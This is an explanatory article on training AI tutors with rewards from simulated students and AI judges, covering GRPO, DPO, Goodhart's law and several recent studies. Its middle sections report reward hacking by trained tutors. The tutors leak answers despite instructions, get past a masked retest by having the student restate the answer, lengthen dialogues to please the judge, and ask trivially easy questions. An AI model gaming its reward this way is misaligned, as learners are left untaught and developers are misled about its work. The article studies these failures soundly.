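# Simulated students and AI graders as rewards for training AI tutors

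## How an AI tutor is trained without real students

An AI tutor is a program that teaches a person through conversation by explaining, asking questions and responding to what the learner writes. Early tutors were expensive to build because people had to write every explanation and feedback rule by hand. Most new ones start from a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing. It can hold a passable conversation about fractions without a script. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems like Khanmigo, the tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students.

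General-purpose language models are mediocre teachers because they are trained to supply answers, and a teacher often has to hold the answer back. Developers therefore train them further, which requires a score that rises when the teaching improves. Collecting such scores from real students takes too long, so developers mostly get them from other language models, some of which play students while others grade the teaching. The central question about this method is whether a higher score means that people learn more.

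Researchers call the tutor being trained the policy, a rule for choosing what to say next. When a child writes that 63 − 29 = 46, the policy might reply "Not quite, it's 34" or "Can you take 9 from 3?" Training changes how probable each reply is.

### A child who never regroups

The child who wrote 46 for 63 − 29 subtracted the 3 from the 9 in the ones column because she couldn't do 3 − 9. In the tens column, she correctly subtracted 2 from 6 to get 4. She left out regrouping (which many adults learned as borrowing), where one of the six tens is exchanged for ten ones and the ones column becomes 13 − 9. Ben Zeev uses this problem to illustrate what psychologists call the "smaller-from-larger" bug.

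An error of this kind is a misconception, a stable, systematic wrong way of reasoning that produces predictable errors. In the 1970s, the computer scientists Brown and Burton treated such errors as small edits to a correct procedure, and *MalruleLib* (2026) is modeled on their work. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) required a diagnosis to predict both which problems a child will get wrong and the digits of her wrong answers. The smaller-from-larger rule predicts that she will answer 43 for 72 − 35 and 351 for 325 − 74, but will get 68 − 25 right because no column needs regrouping. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching agents, counts correct answers like that one as evidence that a child is using the rule, since a careless child would not go wrong on exactly the problems that need regrouping.

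A pupil's bugs may not always be stable. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn describes "bug migration", in which a pupil swaps one bug for another within a short time.

### From the delayed test to the reward

A parent or a school wants the tutor to teach this child so that, some days later and without help, she can work out that 72 − 35 is 37. The usual measure is her learning gain, which is how much her score on problems she solves unaided improves from a test before teaching to a test after it. If she solves two of ten regrouping problems on Monday before the lesson and seven of ten the following Monday, her gain is five problems.

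This number is close to useless as a training signal. A language model improves in small steps, each building on the last, so a run of 1,000 steps that waited a week for every test would take 19 years. The number is also noisy, because the child may have practised with her father or slept badly between the two Mondays. Even with a clean result, the developer cannot tell which of the tutor's twenty remarks helped. Recruiting thousands of children would be expensive, and *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists informed consent, privacy and non-random dropout as difficulties of research on human subjects. Training on real children is also morally objectionable, because a tutor in training tries many bad approaches and the children would be subjected to them.

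Developers respond by replacing the delayed test, link by link, with something quicker to measure.

Testing a child right after the lesson avoids the week's wait, but it still requires a real child and can't measure forgetting. A child can remember a new procedure for ten minutes and return to her old rule by Friday.

A simulated student is a model that produces a learner's answers and replies, used in place of a real learner. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), developers who train tutors with students in the loop either ask experts to role-play the students or prompt language models to do it, which is cheaper. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated third-grader built for teachers to practise on. Its written profile lists misconceptions about subtraction with regrouping that it has to keep throughout the conversation.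 A developer can also reset a simulated student and try eight different tutor replies on exactly the same confusion, which is impossible with a real child. But the developer has to assume that the simulated student gets stuck where a real one would and gets unstuck for the same reasons, which is a lot to assume when the underlying model can already subtract well.

Knowledge tracing only estimates, from a learner's past answers, the probability that the next answer will be right. It doesn't generate answers. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a running estimate for each skill of whether the learner has mastered it. Suppose the child has missed 63 − 29 and 325 − 74 and solved 68 − 25. A tracer that treats regrouping as a separate skill will give a low probability of solving 72 − 35. If the tracer instead treats all subtraction as one skill, it will use the one right answer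 in three to predict a middling probability for every problem, which is too high for problems that need regrouping and too low for the rest. Developers can use the predicted probability to score the tutor's last remark, so the choice of skills affects the reward.

The last replacement drops the student's answer too, so no student, real or simulated, has to solve a subtraction problem. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score a text or a dialogue, here for teaching quality or clarity. The developer gives it the transcript of the subtraction lesson and a rubric that covers whether the tutor locates the error and leaves the child something to do. The judge then returns a score, such as 4 out of 5. This score is a proxy for learning only to the extent that teaching the judge scores highly also helps children learn.

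The score produced at whichever link the developer stops is a proxy reward, meaning a score that a computer can calculate during training and that stands in for the intended outcome, here human learning. Examples are the one point given whenever the simulated child answers 72 − 35 correctly after the lesson and the judge's 4 out of 5.

Published research on AI tutors also tends not to measure whether people learn. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Ten had measured learning in people, and one of those ten had tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. Some of the other 78 built a judge or a simulator and never set out to measure learning, but other developers then use these components to make rewards.

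### Three uses of a score

A developer can use a proxy reward to select among candidates, build preference pairs, or drive reinforcement learning. These methods differ in how strongly they optimize the tutor for the score.

Selection relies least on the score. The developer might score five finished tutors, or eight candidate replies from one tutor to "63 − 29 = 46", and keep the best. The model itself does not change, and it would sometimes have produced the winning reply anyway. At worst, a faulty score leads the developer to choose the worst of the eight replies.

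To build preference pairs, the developer takes two replies to the same message, uses the score to decide which is better, and collects thousands of such pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the model to make the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. If "Can you take 9 from 3?" consistently ranks above "It's 34", the adjusted tutor will lean towards questions, on this sum and on others. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) groups DPO with offline reinforcement learning, which works from data collected beforehand. The score affects the model only through those pairs, because basic DPO doesn't score the new replies that the adjusted model produces.

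Reinforcement learning closes that loop. The policy produces replies, the proxy reward scores them, the training algorithm makes the high scorers more probable, and the changed policy produces the next batch. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a version that compares several attempts at the same problem. Say the tutor holds four separate conversations with the simulated child about 63 − 29, and they score 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.3. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the spread:

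(0.1 − 0.4) / 0.3 = −1; (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.3 ≈ −0.33, twice; (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.3 ≈ 1.67.

It then makes the tutor's words in the fourth conversation more probable and its words in the other three less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If all four conversations had scored 0.9, none would have changed the model. The comparison requires four conversations with the same pupil in the same state of confusion, which is one more reason GRPO suits simulated students. In one set-up in *StudentSim* (2026), for example, the policy is a chess tutor. A general-purpose language model plays the student and revises a move after reading the tutor's guidance, and the quality of the revised move is the reward.

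Pressure on the proxy rises from selection to DPO to reinforcement learning because each method searches further than the one before. Selection picks from existing candidates. DPO moves the model towards the preferences in a fixed collection. Reinforcement learning keeps searching near whatever scored well last time, so if the proxy overrates some peculiar kind of reply, a long enough run will probably find and repeat it. This order is only a rule of thumb. Choosing the best of a hundred thousand candidates may well put more pressure on the proxy than a short run of GRPO, and DPO with fresh pairs every round comes close to reinforcement learning. Developers commonly ease the pressure by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model strays far from the original.

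### Goodhart's law and two ways to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes this alongside the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording of what is now called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests become less closely correlated. They add that the size of such effects depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised.

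A tutor's reward can be wrong from the start. Suppose it is based on a test that contains only subtractions like 68 − 25, which need no regrouping. The child gets full marks before and after the lesson, whether or not she has learned to regroup. A developer can discover this problem before any training by checking whether the scores of ordinary lessons are related to what real children learned from them.

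A reward can be adequate until the policy trains on it. For example, a reward might give a point when the simulated child answers 63 − 29 correctly after the lesson. Ordinary tutors seldom give away the answer, so in their lessons the score tracks understanding. Reinforcement learning may then produce a tutor that mentions 34 in passing (answer leakage). The simulated child repeats it, and the score rises while the teaching gets worse. An LLM judge that favors long replies can fail in the same way. The comparison with ordinary lessons would not have revealed the problem, because it occurs in lessons that no ordinary tutor gives. The developer therefore has to repeat the check on the trained tutor, with real learners.

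Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this distinction. They call a score a proxy if it has any positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. For a tutor, the base policy would be the model before this training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy. The test without regrouping falls outside the definition because it never correlated with anything of interest. If a tutor's score doubles while its pupils learn exactly as much as before, that isn't reward hacking under this definition, even though the training was wasted. Over-optimisation is a more useful term for tutoring because it means training so hard on a proxy reward that the proxy keeps rising while the desired outcome either stalls or falls.

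Which of the two happens depends partly on the kind of mistakes the proxy makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works this out for a very simple model, in which the measure M is the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. The top-scoring tutor is somewhat worse than it looks, because lucky errors helped raise its score, but it is still a sensible choice. If errors and true success both follow power laws, and very large errors are more common than very large successes, the relation reverses among the highest scores, and a higher M goes with a lower G. Random errors of half a point in a judge's scores therefore do little harm, but a judge that gives full marks to nonsense once in ten thousand replies is dangerous. A developer who compares five finished tutors may never see the difference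 between these judges. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that weak optimisation may not reveal the breakdown of a proxy at all. A good record in choosing between tutors is therefore not enough to show that a score is suitable as a reward for training one.

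## Rewarding a tutor when a simulated student solves the problem

The most direct proxy reward for a tutor is how often a simulated student solves the problem when it tries again after the lesson. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained mathematics tutors this way. They had to add a penalty for telling the student the answer, because that is the fastest way for a tutor to raise its score.

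### Eight dialogues for each problem

Training involves three language models but changes only the tutor. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, and the judge is the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems come from BigMath, a collection of multi-step mathematics problems. Each has a single number as its answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only problems that the Llama student solved in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, so that help could make a difference. The student solves about 25% of the problems on its own, and the untrained tutor 66%.

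For each problem, the tutor holds eight dialogues with the student, each at most 16 turns long. Either the student opens with an attempt, which may be right or wrong, or the tutor opens. When a dialogue ends, the student writes eight complete solutions with the whole conversation in context, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. The judge also reads the conversation. GRPO then compares the eight dialogues, as it compared the four conversations about 63 − 29. The reward comes only at the end and applies to everything the tutor wrote, so a good question in turn 3 gets the same credit as a clumsy one in turn 7.

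A training run took two days on four graphics processors, cost about $400 and covered only about a fifth of the problems.

### The price of telling

The reward for one dialogue is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

The first term, r_sol, is the solve rate after the dialogue. If six of the eight sampled answers are right, it is 0.75. The second, r_ped, is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't. The judge is given two prompts, one about whether the tutor gave away the answer or solved the key steps, and the other about whether the tutor's messages were short, natural and respectful. It answers each prompt twice, and r_ped is 0 if any of the four verdicts is a rejection. The developer sets the penalty λ, which is subtracted from the reward if the dialogue is rejected. If the dialogue is accepted, r_ped − 1 is 0, so nothing is subtracted.

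Suppose the tutor states the answer in one dialogue and the student copies it in all eight attempts. Then r_sol = 1 and r_ped = 0, so the dialogue scores 1 − λ. In another dialogue about the same problem, the tutor asks guiding questions, the student gets four of eight attempts right, and the judge accepts the dialogue. It scores 0.5 for any λ. The dialogue that gives away the answer scores higher at λ = 0 (1 versus 0.5), the same at λ = 0.5, and lower at λ = 0.75 (0.25 versus 0.5).

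More generally, leaking raises the tutor's reward whenever λ is smaller than the resulting gain in solve rate. That gain can't exceed 1, so when λ is at least 1, no rejected dialogue can score higher than an accepted one. Raising λ further still affects training, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. A larger penalty widens the spread, so differences in solve rate among the accepted dialogues count for less.

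The penalty has no effect when the judge rejects all eight dialogues about a hard problem. Each dialogue loses λ, so the penalty cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The algorithm then reinforces whichever dialogue had the highest solve rate, which may well be the one that leaked the answer most openly. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version in which a rejected dialogue scores −λ regardless of what the student solved. If the judge rejects all eight dialogues under this version, they all score the same and the tutor learns nothing from that problem. At λ = 1, the tutor trained with the hard version leaked in 5.3% of test dialogues, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary version, but the gain in solve rate also fell by about half, from 24.7 points to 12.6.

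### Results at different fines

The table shows results on the 500 test problems. The gain is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus its solve rate before, in percentage points. To measure leakage, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues switched to a judge from another model family, Google's Gemma3-27B, so that a tutor could not benefit from quirks of the judge used in its training. The pedagogy score comes from a separate model in the benchmark MathTutorBench, which was not used in the reward.

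| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with leakage (%) | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
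| Trained on the judge's verdict alone | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 | −1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Training without a penalty for leaking the solution tripled the gain in solve rate, but the tutor gave the solution away in nine out of ten dialogues, even though its instructions always forbade this. At λ = 1.5, the tutor kept a gain of 21.2 points with 5.4% leakage, both better than the untrained model. Between these settings, the results don't change steadily with λ. Leakage rises from λ = 0.75 to λ = 1, and the tutor trained at λ = 1.25 has a higher solve rate than the one trained at λ = 0.75. Chance differences between training runs could easily explain this, so developers shouldn't expect small changes in λ to have predictable effects.

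The 36.2-point gain is surprisingly small for a tutor that nearly always gives away the answer, probably because the tutor has to solve the problem itself and often gets it wrong. The student starts at about 25% and ends near 61%, a little below the 66% the tutor scores alone. So the solve rate partly measures the tutor's own mathematical ability, which would help explain why the much larger DeepSeek V3 scores highest on it without any training as a tutor.

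Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried two other ways of training a tutor on judged dialogues. A multi-turn form of DPO, with 36,000 preference pairs, raised the solve rate by 16.4 points with 35.6% leakage, close to the untrained model's results. Imitating only the accepted dialogues raised the solve rate by just 8.9 points and made the tutor worse at mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 86.8% to 79.5%, while a tutor trained with reinforcement learning scored 86.1%.

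### Two rankings of the same tutors

DeepSeek V3 has the largest gain in solve rate of the tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compared, but the third-lowest pedagogy score, −1.5. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model built for tutoring, has the highest pedagogy score, 6.8, but the second-smallest gain in solve rate, 4.3 points. A developer choosing among these tutors would therefore pick a different one depending on which score they used.

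Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leaking answers so strictly that it fails students who need direct help. That is plausible, but LearnLM's questions might also work well for a twelve-year-old and not for Llama, which may need the missing step spelled out because it can't work it out from a hint. The table is consistent with both explanations. The study included no real students, so its results can't show which ranking is right.

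A tutor that withholds the answer can still teach the wrong thing. In one test problem, a student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. She must have entered 81, so the correct key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained at λ = 0.75 leads its student to 81, assures it that "we're not giving the answer away", and congratulates it on the wrong answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this dialogue as an example of good guidance, while their example of bad teaching is a dialogue in which DeepSeek V3 solves the same problem itself and correctly gets 6,561.

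If the judge accepts such a lesson and the student then answers 81 every time, the tutor scores 0. A tutor that just announces the correct answer, 6,561, scores 1 − λ, which is 0.25 at λ = 0.75 and −0.5 at λ = 1.5. With the larger penalty, the tutor therefore scores higher for teaching the wrong answer than for announcing the correct one.

### What the solve rate measures

For the child who answered 46 to 63 − 29, this retest would mean solving 63 − 29 again with the transcript of the lesson in front of her. Even if the tutor never mentioned the answer, 34, the transcript may contain "13 − 9 = 4" in the tutor's words, so she only has to combine the steps. The retest doesn't check whether she can solve a different problem, such as 72 − 35, or work without the transcript.

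The simulated student couldn't pass a later test, because its weights, the numbers that hold whatever a model has learned, stay fixed throughout. Everything it gains from the lesson is in the text in front of it, and without that text its solve rate falls back to 25%. The solve rate therefore measures how much a conversation helps a model that reads it just before answering one particular question. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would be the real measure of learning.

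The retest still has an advantage over a judge's opinion, because a program can check the answer against a known number. The student's difficulties are also real rather than acted, since Llama fails most of these problems. But Llama is one model with one set of weaknesses, and the choice of student matters. In *StudentSim*, for instance, reinforcement learning made a chess tutor less accurate when its reward depended on a general-purpose model playing the student.

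Answer leakage also occurs outside mathematics. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor for groups of medical students. In early experiments, the reward emphasized whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis before the students had examined the evidence.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a successor from the same university, ETH Zurich, changes the retest instead of adjusting the penalty. The simulated student gets a new problem with the same structure. For example, after a lesson on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, it has to find the sum for 34,034. It can still see the conversation, but every tutor message is replaced by "(hidden)", so only its own messages can help.

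They also measure the gain relative to the room for improvement:

gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a simulated student solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 7 of 16 after it, its failures drop from 12 to 9. The gain is the share of failures eliminated, 3/12 or 0.25. If the score falls, the gain is instead the score after the lesson minus the score before it.

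As expected, handing over the solution earned tutors no extra reward under this test, but they still did it. When Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor on this gain alone, it handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, with a gain of 0.23. They then added a rule that the tutor received a fixed reward of −0.2 if it made a mathematical mistake or handed over the solution. Handovers fell to 31%, while the gain was almost unchanged at 0.25. The student did about equally well whether it worked out the solution or was told it, so rewarding the gain did not discourage telling. This comparison rests on one training run per version, with one size of model.

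The simulated gain also distinguishes poorly between tutors. An untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues had a gain of 0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in about 5%, had a gain of 0.21. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and they use other benchmarks to support their claims about teaching quality.

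Their leakage judge is stricter than the earlier one. It counts a tutor as leaking if the tutor names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?". By this standard, a released tutor from the 2025 work leaks in 83% of dialogues, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaks in 93%, compared with 29% when Gemma3 was the judge. The tutors' instructions also differed between the two studies, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but a leakage rate is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

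The tutors also found ways around the new test. During development, some told the student the answer and asked it to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own words, where the mask didn't apply. The share of the tutor's moves that asked for independent work also fell to zero. A good teacher gradually withdraws help and sets the pupil a problem to do alone, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each training dialogue covers only one.

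### Rewarding the next answer

All these rewards are given at the end of the dialogue. But Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, score each tutor message separately. They use LLMKT, a language model that does knowledge tracing on conversations. It estimates the probability that the student's next reply will be correct, using the dialogue up to the tutor's latest message and labels for the skills involved. Given one reply that turned out correct and one that turned out incorrect, it assigns the correct one a higher probability 76% of the time.

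Their score for a message is

s = λ · y + (1 − λ) · r

where y is LLMKT's probability and r is a rating from GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o rates the message against a rubric that covers accuracy, progress, hints, encouragement and whether the tutor withholds the answer. The symbol λ has a different job here: it is the weight on correct answers, and Scarlatos and colleagues set it to 0.5.

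The training data included four candidate messages at each point in a dialogue, one from the human tutor and three from language models of varying quality. Two candidates formed a preference pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1, which yielded 9,662 training pairs. Llama 3.1 8B first learned to imitate GPT-4o's messages and was then trained on the pairs with DPO. The average predicted chance of a correct reply rose from 0.47 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained model scored 9.37 out of 10 on the rubric, about the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

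In one example, the improvement comes from asking an easier question. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and a student has left out what she paid. GPT-4o explains that half a dozen costs her $25, so she makes $5 on it, and asks for the total profit. LLMKT predicts a 0.59 chance that the student will answer correctly. The DPO tutor asks "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which raises the predicted chance to 0.84. Both messages scored 10 on the rubric, so their combined scores would be 0.795 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a preference pair favouring the easier question.

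Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised y, the predicted chance that the student answers the tutor's latest question correctly, mainly by posing more manageable tasks. Good teachers do this too, but the tutor could also raise y without teaching anything. If it gave 68 − 25, which needs no regrouping, to the child who never regroups, y would be high, but she would keep using her rule. Only the rubric discourages the tutor from doing this.

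Predicting the student's next answer makes it possible to credit single tutor messages, with little computation and without a student having to write anything. A developer could also fit the predictor to records of real pupils. LLMKT, however, was trained on MathDial, a collection of dialogues in which people hired online played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so it learned to predict a language model's mistakes. Its predictions also cover only the next reply, so they cannot show whether the student could solve the whole problem, let alone a new one.

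The result of 0.65 also comes from the same predictor that had chosen the training pairs. As a check, two university students ranked messages at 50 points in the dialogues by how likely each was to bring a correct reply. The DPO tutor came out ahead, with an average rank of 1.75 against 2.13 for GPT-4o. But the two students' rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so the check adds little evidence.

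### PEARL: grading the lesson instead of the answer

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the solve rate out of the reward. A judge reads the complete dialogue and scores it on eight dimensions: accuracy, control of answer leakage, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition (getting the student to reflect on its own reasoning), adaptation to the student, and emotional support. Reaching the right answer counts as part of completeness. If the judge finds the tutoring incomplete, all eight scores become zero.

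Chang and colleagues also apply the GRPO calculation, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread, to each dimension separately before averaging, so that the dimensions count equally. Suppose the eight dialogues about a problem range from 0.1 to 0.9 on leakage control but only from 0.7 to 0.9 on emotional support. In a plain average, leakage control would have about four times the influence. In their tests, normalizing each dimension separately raised the leakage-control score from 74.1 to 84.7 out of 100. However, it also makes trivial differences on a dimension where all eight dialogues do well count as much as large differences on other dimensions.

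Reinforcement learning on these scores lengthened the average dialogue from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, presumably because a longer lesson gives the tutor more chances to show each quality that the judge scores. Chang and colleagues added a penalty for extra turns. Ten extra turns lowered a score of 0.9 by less than 0.02, but the average dialogue still shrank to 6.9 rounds. This is probably because training divides by the spread of the scores, so when eight dialogues score alike in everything but length, even a tiny difference in length determines which ones are favored.

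The finished tutor, PEARL, averaged 84.2 out of 100 with an outside evaluator, Gemini-3.1-Pro, compared with 69.1 for the model it started from, 85.7 for GPT-5.1 and 90.4 for Gemini-3-Flash. The evaluator isn't quite independent, because the judge used in training was itself trained on 803,000 assessments by a closely related model, Gemini-3-Pro. Blind comparisons by experienced teachers are better evidence. Counting ties as half, the teachers preferred PEARL to its starting model 66% of the time, but to GPT-5.1 only 43% of the time.

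PEARL's judge also agreed with the teachers on which dialogue was better in 82% of 300 pairs. The MathTutorBench model, which produced the pedagogy scores for DeepSeek V3 and LearnLM, agreed with them in 50.7%, about the rate expected by chance. It scores replies one at a time, so it may be poorly suited to judging whole dialogues, but the result is a reason not to favor LearnLM based on that score.

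PEARL's simulated student is more elaborate than a Llama model on its own. For each problem, a language model lists the pieces of knowledge the solution requires, and fixed rules, drawn largely from standard mathematics curricula, determine which pieces depend on which. The simulator records which pieces the student has mastered and updates the record after every exchange. A separate profile sets how active, persistent, quick to understand, articulate and attentive the student is. At each turn, the simulator first chooses a type of action for the student, such as attempting a step, asking for help or drifting off topic, and then writes the student's words. All eight dialogues in a group begin with the same student in the same state.

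Chang and colleagues found that this student's answers became more accurate as they raised its ability settings. Human experts asked to tell its replies from those of real pupils were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right slightly more often when judging replies from two older simulators. When those older simulators played the student, the trained tutor still outscored the starting model, by 11.0 and 14.9 points on PEARL's own judge.

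The simulated students were rather good at mathematics. About two thirds of their turns contained a correct attempt, and only 1.7% showed a misconception. A tutor that trains with them therefore gets very little practice with a child who keeps applying a wrong rule.

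## Rewarding an explanation by what a model reader can do with it

A worksheet or written explanation has to work without any conversation, so a developer can score it using a model that reads the text and then does a measurable task, with no need for a simulated student that can reply. The model might predict how a pupil will do on a test, assign a probability to the correct solution, or judge whether a solution is right. Any of these can serve as a proxy reward, on the assumption that a text that helps the model will also help a person.

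### Predicting a pupil's test score

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) first asked language models to play the student. They told GPT-4 to act as a beginner watching a Khan Academy video about systems of equations, and gave it a quiz of 14 word problems after every few sentences of the transcript. After six sentences, GPT-4 solved about 40% of the problems, although the narrator hadn't yet written down an equation.

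They then asked GPT-3.5 for predictions instead of answers. It reads a worksheet, a test question and a description of an eighth-grader, with ratings from 1 to 5 for setting up systems of equations and for solving them. It then gives the probability that this pupil will answer correctly. The average over the test questions is the predicted post-test score. Leaving out the worksheet gives a predicted pre-test score.

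He-Yueya and colleagues checked such predictions against two known findings about learning. One, the expertise reversal effect, is that worked examples help beginners more than practice does, but this advantage fades as learners gain knowledge. In one experiment, 42 girls in Year 9 at a Sydney school either solved eight problems themselves or received full solutions to four of the eight. The solutions helped the weaker half and made no significant difference to the stronger half. GPT-3.5's predictions for 120 invented pupils showed the same pattern.

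The other finding, the variability effect, is about how much the problems on a worksheet should vary. In an experiment with 60 technical-school students, varied problems led to better test results than near-identical ones when the problems came with solutions. When the students had to solve the problems themselves, variety made no difference, supposedly because their working memory was already full. The predictions matched this result too.

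He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training text probably included accounts of both effects. They used new problems on a different topic and didn't name the effects in the prompts, so the model at least had to apply the findings to unfamiliar material. But a reward requires predicting which of two reasonable worksheets will teach more, which is much harder than predicting that beginners will benefit from worked examples.

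GPT-4 then wrote worksheets to raise the predicted score for a pupil rated 1 on both skills. The starting worksheet had a predicted score of 20 out of 100 and contained one worked example, a single addition about the sugar in a cake. At each of 19 steps, GPT-4 received the scoring program, but not the test questions, and up to eight of the best worksheets so far with their scores. It then wrote three more. The predicted scores rose and then levelled off. GPT-4 itself didn't change, so this is closer to selection than to reinforcement learning, although each batch builds on the best earlier worksheets.

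He-Yueya and colleagues print two of the resulting worksheets, with predicted scores of 34 and 87. The lower-scoring one gives general advice, such as "identify your variables", while the other provides the equations for every problem. However, none of the three problems on the higher-scoring worksheet has a sensible answer. In one, a zoo has 29 giraffes and zebras, and there are two more giraffes than three times the number of zebras. A pupil who follows the hints correctly will get 6.75 zebras. The answers to the other two problems are 6⅔ theatre seats and 10⅔ tulips. Only one of the four problems on the lower-scoring worksheet has this flaw, though in another, crows have four legs. Two worksheets are too few to show how common such errors were, but GPT-3.5 evidently predicted a high score without solving the problems.

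He-Yueya and colleagues also recruited 95 people with a teaching background to compare ten worksheets in pairs, and kept the ratings of the 56 who passed an attention check. The teachers' preferences correlated with the predicted scores at 0.66, but with only ten worksheets, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91. One of the ten was the poor starting worksheet, which probably made agreement easier, and the teachers often couldn't tell apart worksheets with predicted scores between 60 and 90. No pupil used any of the worksheets. The researchers recommend the method for rough screening before studies with students, which seems about right.

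### Rewarding a teacher for a probable solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a model to write explanations for another model. The teacher receives a problem and its correct solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward depends on the probability the student assigns to the correct solution. This gives the teacher a usable score even for a poor explanation, whereas a reward for right answers is zero until the student first answers correctly.

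The reward for one explanation is

r = r_SS − λ · r_KL

where

r_SS = average(log p) + α · minimum(log p)

r_KL = average(D) + α · maximum(D)

In the first term, p is the probability that the student assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct solution. The logarithm of a probability is 0 for certainty and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Suppose the student gives the three tokens of a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −2.30, which average −0.88. With α at 0.01, the value Cetin and colleagues used, r_SS is −0.90. If a better explanation raises the third probability to 0.5, r_SS rises to −0.35.

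The second term, r_KL, penalises explanations that make sense only to someone who already has the solution. It uses D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. At every token of the explanation, D compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's. The teacher has the solution when it computes them, and the student does not. For example, suppose an explanation of 63 − 29 includes the answer, "34", and the teacher is certain that this token comes next. If the explanation opens with "The answer is 34" and the student gives "34" a 2% chance, D is 3.9 at that token. If the explanation works through the columns first, so that the student gives "34" a 50% chance, D is 0.7.

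The minimum and maximum keep a single baffling step from being averaged out in a long explanation. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3, which made the parts of the reward roughly equal in size at the start of training.

The teacher and the student were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Training used almost 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, and GRPO compared 64 explanations of each. Cetin and colleagues then trained new student models on the finished teacher's explanations and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. These students averaged 49.5%, compared with 39.2% for the same model without this training and 46.6% for students trained on the edited reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.2% with the small teacher's explanations and 71.5% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

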